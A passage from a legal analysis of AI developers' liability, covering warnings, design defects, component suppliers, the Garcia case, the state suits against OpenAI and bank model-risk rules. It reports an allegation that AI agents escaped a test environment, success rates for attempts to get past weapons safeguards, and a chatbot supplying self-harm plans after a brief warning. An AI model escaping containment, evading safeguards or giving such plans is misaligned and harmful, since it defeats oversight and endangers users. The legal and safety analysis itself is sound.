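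The test also has to resemble real use. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean and colleagues, 2026), language models tested alone on descriptions of medical cases named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. Members of the public who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases, no better than people who did not use the models. A developer that published only the first figure would have misled anyone building a service for patients. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

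Developers can fairly object that they cannot measure every task that thousands of customers might invent, and that a published failure rate goes out of date with the next version. Failures are also harder to count in language than in, say, medical scans, because an answer can be partly right, a difficulty that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses. A developer should still pass on any rate it has already measured. If its own tests show the model omitting allergies and it tells the hospital only that the model "may make mistakes", its warning is vaguer than what it knows. For tasks it has not tested, it can at least say so.

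### Risks the developer discovers later

Developers often learn about a weakness only after customers have built products on the model. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) covers warnings after a sale. It makes a seller liable for harm to people or property if it fails to warn when a reasonable seller would have done so, which depends on four conditions:

1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
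2. It can identify the people to warn, and can reasonably assume that they do not know about the risk.
3. It can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

All four must be present. In *Lewis v. Ariens Co.* (2001), Massachusetts' highest court adopted this approach but rejected the claim of a man who had hurt his hand in a second-hand snow thrower. The manufacturer had no practical way to find everyone who might have bought one of its old machines second-hand. Some other states impose no duty to warn about dangers that a seller discovers only after the sale.

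An API developer knows which accounts use which version of the model, so it would struggle to argue that it could not find the people to warn, unless it sells through a reseller. A victim might not need section 10, because she could argue that the developer supplies the model again with every request, so the ordinary duty to warn never stopped.

The fourth condition means the developer doesn't have to announce every discovery. Researchers constantly find new ways to make models misbehave, and a weekly list of them would make the serious ones easy to miss. But a developer may still need to give notice after fixing the model. If it fixes the allergy problem in March without telling the hospital, the hospital still has February's summaries on file, and its doctors may be relying on them.

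Section 10 would not help the lenders in the loan case, because it does not cover purely financial losses.

### Disclosure in finance

Customers can suffer heavy losses when a company finds an error in its model and keeps quiet. AXA Rosenberg, a group of investment firms, managed clients' money with a computer model. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US financial markets regulator, senior staff learned in June 2009 that a coding error had disabled one of the model's main controls on risk. A senior official told colleagues to keep the error quiet and not to fix it yet. The group blamed its poor results on market volatility and other causes. It told clients about the error only in April 2010, after learning that the SEC was about to inspect it.

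The error affected more than 600 portfolios and caused $217 million in losses. In February 2011, AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay that amount and pay a $25 million penalty, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. Later that year its co-founder Barr Rosenberg accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a lifetime ban from the securities industry.

A general statement that any investment model can contain errors would not have helped these clients, who needed to know about the specific error in this model so that they could move their money or demand a repair. The comparison with AI developers is limited because an investment adviser owes its clients a duty of loyalty that a software supplier normally does not owe its customers, and the SEC sued under a statute written for advisers. But a claimant would look in a developer's test logs for the same kind of evidence that hurt AXA Rosenberg, which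 was a record of what its managers knew and when.

Credit rating agencies had relied on disclaimers for much longer. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) told investors that their ratings were opinions about credit risk, not statements of fact or recommendations to buy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many structured products (investments that bundle mortgages or other debts), and investors lost heavily when those products collapsed.

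The "opinion" label did protect the agencies in some cases. Five Ohio public pension funds sued over $457 million in losses, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Ohio Police & Fire Pension Fund v. Standard & Poor's* (2012). The judges treated a rating as a prediction, and held that a prediction is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong.

Other investors got further in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley* (2009), where a New York federal judge let fraud claims proceed over ratings that the agencies had supplied for a small group of investors. She held that the disclaimers did not protect the agencies from liability for misleading ratings, because an opinion can be actionable if the person giving it doesn't believe it or has no reasonable basis for it. The agencies settled in 2013.

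The US government and a group of states then accused S&P of inflating ratings to win business from the banks that paid for them. S&P argued that its public statements about being objective and independent were "puffery", the legal term for boasts too vague for anyone to reasonably rely on, but a federal judge disagreed. S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle in 2015, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017 to settle similar claims. Neither settlement produced a court ruling on how much protection a disclaimer gives.

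The disclaimers explained what kind of statement a rating was, which helped protect agencies when an honest rating turned out wrong. They gave much less protection to an agency accused of knowing its ratings were unreliable. A developer that labels its model's output "not professional advice" should expect roughly the same protection.

### Marketing that contradicts the warning

A company can undo its own warning by advertising. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court of California upheld a drug company's liability for the death of a patient who had taken its antibiotic. The printed warnings disclosed that the drug could cause a fatal blood disorder, but the company had promoted it so vigorously that a jury could find the company had persuaded doctors to disregard the warnings.

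State attorneys general now make a related argument against OpenAI under consumer protection laws. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety about harmful products, and report that the states also accuse OpenAI of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports a further allegation that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing.

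The states' legal theories differ in ways that matter for warnings. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements, for instance about human oversight and suitability for teenagers, and that it deceived users by hiding features that make them dependent (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). Iowa also accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

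Florida had sued in June, attacking the advertising in more detail. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's advertisements promoted ChatGPT for diagnosing crop problems, keeping a family farm's records and managing healthcare without disclosing that it can be wrong. The complaint quotes chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". OpenAI can point to the notice on ChatGPT's screen, but the test under US consumer protection law is generally the overall impression that a company creates, which small print does not necessarily correct.

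Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* that Texas sued on 23 October, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation and trying to hold Altman personally liable. In November, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI assured the public that it tested unreleased models under strict control and constant oversight, and then missed signs that its AI agents had escaped the test environment.

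These are all allegations. In response to the October suits, OpenAI said it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and works with outside experts who review its policies and the model's behaviour (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Fortune reports that the states' allegations may all concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections. The states answered that it was far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

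The suits mainly concern a product that OpenAI offers to the public under its own name, and a bank that buys API access may not count as a consumer under these statutes. The bank could still use sales material as evidence. If a developer's representative told the bank that the model was "safe for lending" while the documentation warned about forged applications, the bank could rely on the reasoning in *Stevens*. A vague slogan about trustworthy AI would help the bank less than a specific claim about a particular task.

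How a company presents a model may also affect what people believe about it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that messages presenting models as companions changed people's beliefs about what the models could think and feel. The effect on how much people relied on the models' answers was less straightforward, so a claimant would still need evidence about her own case.

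### Warning someone who can stop the misuse

The discussion so far assumes that the person warned wants to avoid the harm. Telling the fraud ring that the assistant can write convincing false applications is closer to advertising than to warning, and presuming that people heed adequate warnings doesn't help the ring's victims. A caution inside the answer is no better. The Florida Attorney General cites researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate who posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning before supplying detailed plans for drug use or self-injury.

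The developer should therefore warn those who can block the misuse, in this case the software firm and the lenders. They need to know how the fraud works, which accounts or phrases to look for, and whom to contact at the developer. A lender that knows this could, for example, phone an applicant's employer on a number it found itself instead of the one on the form.

A public system card with this kind of detail, such as exactly which identity checks the assistant defeats, would also help criminals commit fraud. The developer could publish the general risk and send the details privately to lenders and software firms, keeping a record of what it sent. A lender that received only the public version might later complain that it was too vague, and the developer would have to explain why it withheld the rest.

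The private warning is useful only if its recipients can act on it. A large bank has a fraud team, but a small lender that approves loans automatically may have nobody to read the warning. If neither the lender nor the software firm can tell a fraudulent application from a genuine one, warning them won't help, and the developer must prevent the fraud itself by changing the model or monitoring requests.

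## Decide whether the model should have been made safer

A victim who cannot fault the warning can still bring a design defect claim, arguing that the developer should have sold a safer model. A good warning is a much weaker defense against this claim than against a claim of failure to warn.

### Weighing a safer design

Most US states judge a design by weighing its risks against its benefits (the risk-utility test). Under the Restatement (Third), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The claimant normally has to identify that alternative. Some states, including Florida, instead consider whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

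California makes design claims easier to prove. Under its standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, the claimant need only show that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing her harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious the harm could be, how likely it was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been.

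In the loan case, a victim might propose a model that refuses to produce payslips. Jurors would weigh the forgeries this prevents against the trouble it causes small businesses that use the model to prepare payslips for their staff. They would also ask how easily the fraud ring could have made the payslips with ordinary software.

Under comment l to section 2 of the Restatement (Third), a company that could reasonably have designed a risk out of its product cannot rely on a warning that leaves much of that risk in place. The comment explains that users may never receive a warning, may be inattentive, or may have too little reason to follow it. If no safer design is reasonable, an adequate warning will normally be enough.

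The Texas Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was fitting a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel when the tyre exploded and injured him. A prominent label on the tyre warned against doing this and showed an explosion throwing a worker into the air. Martinez argued that the company should have strengthened the edge of the tyre, as some competitors had, but he did not claim that the label was inadequate. The court upheld a verdict in his favour over a dissent.

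Martinez was careless but meant no harm. Product liability lawyers call that misuse too, because they apply the word to almost any use the maker did not intend. A maker has to design for misuse it can reasonably foresee, but not for conduct so unreasonable, unusual and costly to prevent that nobody could expect the maker to design for it. The Restatement's example of such conduct is a student who climbs the back of a wooden chair to reach a high shelf.

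A company can sometimes foresee crime as well. In 1986, Diane Elsroth died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide, less than four years after similar poisonings killed seven people around Chicago. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal judge in New York weighed the risks and benefits of the packaging and ruled for the manufacturer without a trial. The package had three tamper-resistant features, more than federal rules required, and no affordable package could have kept out every determined poisoner. A developer could make the same argument if a skilled criminal got past its safeguards, provided that those safeguards were reasonable.

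### Makers of component parts

The developer might also argue that it supplied only one part of someone else's product. Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third), a component supplier is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

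A steel mill's customers make bridges, knives and prams. As with warnings, making the mill answer for every design would require it to become an expert in all of them, and it has no power to change them. The pram company already understands prams, and it chose the steel. A switch maker is in the same position as the mill. Ramakrishnan also cites *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), in which California's highest court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the unknown hazards of every product that might be used with theirs.

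This protection does not cover a switch that sticks in the "on" position, which is defective in any machine. A switch maker that helps design a machine's controls can also be liable for a dangerous layout, even if its switch works. But the drafters did not want to discourage suppliers from helping their customers, so technical advice alone does not count as substantial participation.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

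The Florida ruling of 21 May 2025 that treated a chatbot as a product also applied the component-parts rule to a language model. Sewell Setzer, 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to AI characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before anyone had tested the evidence. At that stage, a judge must assume the complaint's factual allegations are true and decide whether they would support a valid claim. The case never went to trial, so no court found that Google or Character Technologies did what Garcia alleged.

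*Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarizes her allegations. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021, they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had also raised concerns that people might read too much meaning into a model's words. Google still encouraged the two men to keep developing the technology. They left in November 2021 to form Character Technologies, whose model, according to the complaint, "was invented and initially built at Google".

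In May 2023, Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud services and specialised chips in return for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, the start-up announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a licence to its model. Google also rehired both founders.

Google argued that the app contained none of its proprietary parts and that Google had not substantially participated in integrating any. Conway agreed that publishing research that a start-up later copied would not make Google a component supplier. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app ran on Google's architecture. On participation, she alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. She also alleged that integrating such a human-like model made the app defective, because the model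 led her son to read too much into what the characters wrote. Conway held that these allegations were enough.

She contrasted Google's alleged role with that of a car-seat maker in an earlier Florida case. The seat maker had designed seats with the car company Saturn, but the court held that this was not substantial participation because most components are designed to work inside a finished product.

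The comparison exposes a weak point in the ruling, because working with a customer on the design of its seats seems closer to integration than renting computing power to one. A cloud company does not usually help decide how a chatbot talks to teenagers. If supplying essential computing power were enough, many cloud hosts would lose the protection of the component-parts rule. A court that had heard evidence might have wanted more proof that Google helped shape the app.

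Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge and substantial help. The complaint described internal Google reports about LaMDA's dangers, and Conway held that these could support an inference that Google knew the start-up was distributing a defective product. She distinguished Google from Twitter, which had escaped liability for terrorists' use of a platform open to everybody, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies. A developer that sells the same API access to thousands of customers looks more like Twitter, at least until it tailors its services to one of them.

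Google told Reuters that it strongly disagreed with the decision. It said that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google did not create, design or manage the app or any component of it (Brittain, 2025).

Conway also limited product claims to those that arose from defects in the Character.AI app, such as its failure to check users' ages, and excluded those that arose from ideas or expressions within it. By that reasoning, a victim in the loan case would do better to argue that the assistant's designers let one account apply under forty names than to argue that its prose was too persuasive.

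A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had settled with Character Technologies, its founders and Google (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was still "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*).

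Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by lawyers for the family, presents the ruling as a way to sue large companies that fund and equip harmful products. Other claimants now have a practical reason to try this, because those suppliers may be the only defendants worth suing when the company that built the product cannot pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, and its chief executive partly blamed legal and regulatory troubles, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says it is seeking to sell, license or dispose of substantially all its assets.

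### Whether a foundation model is like steel

Google could dispute that it had supplied any part of Character.AI. A developer that sells API access can't make that argument, because its customer's product sends a request to the developer's model every time someone uses it. The developer has to argue instead that its model was not defective and that it did not play a substantial part in designing the product.

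In some ways the developer resembles a steel mill. It did not decide to build a loan assistant or choose who could use one, and it may know nothing about lending. Ramakrishnan thinks the worry about insurance may be even stronger for models than for ordinary components. He imagines a university that takes a copy of a developer's model and carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is misdiagnosed, Ramakrishnan would hold the developer strictly liable only if it had some reason to expect the university to be careless.

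But the Restatement's drafters reasoned that a basic raw material such as sand cannot have a defective design, and that is not true of a foundation model, because its developer trains it to answer some requests and refuse others and adjusts how readily it agrees with people. A closer comparison is the truck chassis, which the drafters discussed as a component that works on its own but that other companies can adapt. A chassis maker has to answer for bad brakes, but not for the bad design of a fire engine built on its chassis.

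Courts could therefore ask whether the behaviour that caused the harm would be unsafe in almost any product. A model that forges payslips for anyone who asks is dangerous in a loan assistant, a homework helper or a customer-service bot, so a victim could plausibly call the model a defective component. But the ability to write a clear and persuasive letter from whatever details the user supplies is useful in nearly every product. If it becomes dangerous because a loan assistant never checks the user's identity, the fault lies in the software firm's design.

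Some cases will fall in between. A model that sometimes misses dangerous drug combinations is harmless in a recipe app but could kill someone who uses the start-up's medicines app. The developer's best argument is that it sold a general model and told the founders about this weakness. That argument is much harder to make if the developer advertised the model for medical use.

Unlike a steel mill, a developer can also update its model after a software firm has built a product on it. If an update makes the model more willing to forge documents, the developer introduced the danger, because the software firm's design has not changed. Courts usually judge a design by what was feasible when the company sold the product, so a carmaker need not answer for leaving out a safety device invented five years later. A developer that supplies the model afresh with each request would struggle to argue that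 a safeguard invented last year came too late for it to use.

Developers can also lose their protection by helping too much. A help page about writing system prompts is only technical advice, but the risk is greater if the developer's engineers fine-tune a version for lending, write the assistant's instructions and decide with the software firm which identity checks to leave out. The car-seat case suggests that some courts would tolerate a good deal of cooperation, but *Garcia* suggests that others might let a jury decide. European law makes manufacturers of defective components liable and counts software as a product, so developers there have less room to argue that they merely supplied a part.

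### What safeguards achieve and what they cost

A safer design has to work reasonably well without ruining the product. Some of the clearest published figures on this come from filters Anthropic developed to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The filters are separate models that check users' requests and the main model's answers.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test by Anthropic's researchers of an early version of the filters, using 10,000 artificial attempts to get forbidden help from the model. The filters cut the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. They also made the model 23.7 per cent more expensive to run.

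A year later, Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that a new version refused about 0.05 per cent of real traffic and added roughly 1 per cent to running costs, both much lower than before. In a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, that refusal rate would mean about 500 wrongful refusals. These results weaken the argument that filtering weapons-related content is too expensive, including when it is made by developers that have not tried such filtering.

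The filters do not stop everyone, but as in the Tylenol case, a safeguard can be reasonable without being perfect. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that the institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The later model's safeguards will not stop a determined expert, but they may stop many less skilled people.

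Fraud is harder to filter than requests for detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for those instructions, but an honest loan application and a fraudulent one can look identical. Suppose people submit 100,000 applications through the assistant in a month and 100 of them are fraudulent. A filter that caught 95 per cent of the fraudulent applications and wrongly stopped 0.5 per cent of the honest ones would block 95 fraudulent applications and about 500 honest ones. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how much each fraud costs and how easily an honest applicant can get the decision reversed.

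Safeguards that mistakenly flag harmless questions can do less harm if they don't refuse outright. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that pass queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, according to a company announcement that Ramakrishnan quotes. A researcher whose harmless question triggers the safeguard still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

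Liability can make refusals more common. Ramakrishnan describes a developer deciding how freely its model should discuss safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay only when giving the answer was unjustified, rather than whenever someone used it to hurt themselves, its interests would be closer to everyone else's. This is one of his main reasons for preferring negligence to strict liability, since a general-purpose model benefits many people who never pay the developer for those benefits.

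### Negligence or product liability

Ramakrishnan also objects that product liability directs jurors to the finished model when the fault may lie in how the company behaved. Training is automated, so developers discover much of a model's behaviour afterwards instead of choosing it in advance. If a developer releases a model with a dangerous tendency that better testing would have revealed, jurors can more easily understand the failure to test than imagine an alternative design.

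In another of his examples, software flags suspicious requests for employees to review. How good the software must be and how many employees the developer needs depend on each other. Jurors can consider both together in a negligence case, but in a design case they may have to judge the software alone, even if the harm happened because nobody was reading the flagged requests. Product liability also applies only to things that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model stolen from a developer that stored it carelessly. That gap matters less when a developer sells access through an API.

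Catherine Sharkey, a law professor whom Ramakrishnan calls probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI, answers that a claimant can use a developer's choices about data and testing as evidence of a defective product. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the focus on design will sometimes distort what those choices mean. Claimants can often sue for both product liability and negligence, but this may not solve the problem. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court held that a jury could not find that a vehicle's design was not defective and still find the company negligent for designing it that way.

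Product liability has a practical advantage for victims, who know far less about the model than its developer does. In California, if a victim shows that the model's design caused her harm, the developer has to justify the design. In a negligence case, she may have to hire experts and search years of internal records to find out what the developer did wrong. Because of that expense, she could accept a small settlement or decide not to sue at all.

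Ramakrishnan would address this by adding a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. A victim would have to show that the model's behavior closely resembled a crime or a deliberate wrong, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety. A jury could then infer that the developer had been careless without further evidence of what it did wrong. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had taken reasonable care. The victim would still have to prove that the model caused her harm.

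Ramakrishnan reasons that a blatant malfunction usually means the developer either missed a serious danger it should have found, or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. Courts already make similar inferences in other negligence cases, for example when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Deciding what counts as blatant will be difficult. Ramakrishnan would include a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, but not one that suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

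A developer that had warned about the danger would need different evidence against each claim. Against a design claim, it would have to explain why it did not adopt the safer design. Its best evidence would be a record from before the release comparing how many harmful requests each possible safeguard blocked, how many harmless requests it refused and how much it cost to run. The warning could even hurt the developer, since it shows that the developer foresaw the risk.

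In a negligence case, the warning would count as one precaution among several. The developer would also have to defend its testing, staffing and response to reports of abuse. It might win even though a safer design existed, if it had good reasons at the time for controlling the risk another way.

Under the malfunction doctrine, a warning should rarely prevent a victim from reaching a jury. A clear notice about a particular weakness might lower what a user could legitimately expect, but it could hardly do so for an outsider who never saw it. The people impersonated in the loan case would gain little from the doctrine if the assistant only wrote persuasive applications from details the ring supplied, because it was working as intended. They would have a better argument if the ring had openly asked for a forged payslip and the model had produced one despite its training to refuse. The lenders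 would still have trouble recovering damages, because product liability does not generally cover purely financial losses either.

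## Decide what the buyer must check: how banks govern models they buy

The lenders in the loan case will struggle to recover their money from the developer, so it matters what they could have checked before lending. US bank regulators were telling banks how to check models long before companies sold access to foundation models. Their first principle is that a bank answers for its use of a model, whoever built it. If a bank makes bad loans because a credit score it bought was wrong, it cannot satisfy its examiners (the officials who inspect it) by blaming the vendor.

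This is because the vendor knows how its model works, but only the bank knows which decisions depend on the model's answers and how much it could lose if those decisions are wrong. These differ between banks, so a model that is harmless at one can be dangerous at another.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on the risks of relying on models. Bankers call it SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, banks were to apply the same principles to purchased models as to their own. The guidance also called for vendors to provide information including evidence of how they developed the model, test results, and a clear account of the model's limitations and of uses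 that might cause trouble.

The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026, a change that the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced to national banks. SR 26-2 keeps the main steps but is shorter and leaves banks more freedom. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the changes include a narrower definition of "model" and "streamlined expectations" for validating vendors' models. The agencies still want a bank to understand a vendor's model, but they no longer specify what the vendor should provide.

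### How a bank checks a model

Suppose a bank with $80 billion in assets buys a statistical model that predicts which small businesses will fail to repay their loans. SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes what careful banks do with such a model.

The work begins with a clear statement of the model's purpose, such as estimating the chance that a business with annual sales under $5 million will default within a year. That purpose determines which data and tests are right. The vendor built the model for its own purpose, and the bank needs to know if the vendor studied much larger companies.

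The bank then judges how material the model is, which depends on the model's purpose and on exposure, meaning how much of the bank's business relies on the output. The agencies generally see more risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks. A model that guides $4 billion of lending deserves a thorough check. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it, watch how it performs and note what would make it material later.

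Before first using a model, a bank normally validates it, which means testing for itself whether the model performs as expected. Validation includes examining the model's conceptual soundness, which covers its design, assumptions, data and the tests its builders ran. For example, if the vendor used only loans from 2012 to 2019, the data contain no recession, and the bank should doubt the model's predictions for one.

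Validators also compare the model's predictions with what happened, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. If the model gives each of 2,000 borrowers a 3 per cent chance of default, the bank should expect about 60 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number would rarely exceed 75 by chance, so 110 defaults would suggest that the model needs adjusting or rebuilding. The bank can run this check without waiting a year by using old loans whose outcomes it already knows.

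Throughout this process, the model should face "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the right expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed when they find problems. If the head of lending can simply overrule an analyst who shows that the default model is wrong, the analyst does not provide effective challenge. The agencies care more about how rigorous the review is than about where the reviewers sit in the organisation.

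Sometimes a bank urgently needs to use a model it hasn't finished validating. It should then tell the people who rely on the model about its limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Our example bank might use the model only for loans under $50,000 and have a loan officer review each approval.

After launch, the bank keeps monitoring the model, because a model can get worse without anyone changing it. For example, a lender's fraud-detection software may have learned to spot false applications partly by their clumsy wording. Once fraudsters write with a language model, the clumsiness disappears and the software catches fewer of them. If the software is an ordinary statistical model, SR 26-2 covers it, and monitoring should reveal this kind of decline.

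When a bank wants to use a model for a new purpose, it should consider analyzing that use further and should review its controls. This would apply if the bank's marketing team wanted to set personal credit card limits with the small-business model. The agencies warn that even a sound, accurate model can be high-risk if a bank applies it to the wrong task. This part of the guidance deals most directly with misapplication.

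### The London Whale

A bank can have all these procedures and still get a model badly wrong. In 2012, traders in the London branch of JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. Other traders called one member of the team the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

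The office had to keep its "value at risk", an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day, below a limit. In January 2012 the estimate exceeded that limit. At the end of the month, the bank approved a new model that cut the estimate roughly in half, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

JPMorgan's own task force reported in January 2013 that the employee who developed the model had never built a value-at-risk model before. The model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave about 4.8 per cent instead of about 9.5 per cent. The error made markets look half as volatile as they were, though the task force could not tell exactly how much it had lowered the overall estimate.

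JPMorgan had a specialist group for reviewing models, and SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months. The reviewers noticed the manual spreadsheets and called the process "error prone". After limited testing against past results, they approved the model without requiring a fix first. They understood that the Chief Investment Office would automate the process later, but it never did. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because the office wanted the model quickly.

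JPMorgan built this model itself, so the case is not evidence about vendors. But it gives developers a reason not to assume that a large bank has checked a model properly just because it has a validation department. A developer that wants to rely on a bank's expertise under the sophisticated intermediary rule would be safer knowing what the bank tested and found.

### When the vendor keeps its code and data secret

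Vendors often treat their code, data and methods as trade secrets. The agencies acknowledge this in SR 26-2 but say that the principles of model risk management still apply. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) interprets this to mean that the principles apply even when a bank cannot validate a vendor's model or get the information it asks for.

The bank can still learn a good deal about the model without seeing inside it. It can run the model on its own past loans, or change one fact at a time, such as the borrower's industry, to see whether the prediction changes sensibly. It can also compare the results with those of a simpler model that it understands. If the vendor's model consistently underestimates the risk of lending to restaurants, the bank can add a margin, called an overlay, to every restaurant's predicted risk. An outside firm can do the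 validation if the bank lacks the staff.

A bank learns less from these tests about situations that are missing from its records. A bank with no loans from a recession cannot find out from its own data how the model behaves in one, and may have to ask the vendor. If the vendor will not answer, the bank can limit how much it lends based on the model's output.

The bank should also document, justify and evaluate any changes that adapt the model to its needs. By analogy, if a software firm adapts a foundation model for a lender by fine-tuning it or writing special instructions for it, the lender should test the adapted version, because a good test result for the original model is weak evidence of how the adapted one will perform.

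### What SR 26-2 does not cover

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound practice". In August 2026, the OCC and the FDIC gave that phrase its first binding definition (Crowell & Moring, *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"*, 2026). The Federal Reserve did not join them but has adopted comparable standards through guidance. Under the OCC and FDIC rule, examiners can point out less serious weaknesses informally, but banks don't have to fix them (Arnold & Porter, *OCC and FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision MRAs and Enforcement Framework*, 2026). An examiner who finds a thin validation report may therefore only be able to mention it.

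The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many models or complex ones, or that do business outside traditional community banking. Most small lenders fall outside it, though they often depend on vendors the most. *What small banks want from their vendors in the age of AI* (Ni, 2026) reports that community bank executives want regulatory standards to account for the added risk.

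Most importantly here, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI takes actions such as making a payment. The loan assistant is generative, so SR 26-2 does not apply to it. The assistant might not count as a "model" anyway, since the agencies define a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and the assistant produces prose.

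For tools outside the guidance, the agencies tell banks to set controls using their existing risk management and governance practices. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, similarly argues that procurement, legal, audit and other departments must all update their assumptions. It asks whether a bank could immediately name the person responsible for each AI agent in its critical processes. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request.

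### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already covers other kinds. It also says it prepared the document with AI's help and that a human reviewed and approved it.

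A bank could set stricter controls for agents whose failure or misuse could have more serious consequences, and give less weight to how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may consider. Before deployment, and again after any material change, a bank may write down what a system is and isn't for, who can use it, what data it can reach, what it can do, and when a person must review or suspend it. For the loan assistant, a lender might write that the tool drafts applications but does not verify identities, and that it must stop if one account applies under a second name. Writing this down would have forced the lender to ask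 who was checking identities.

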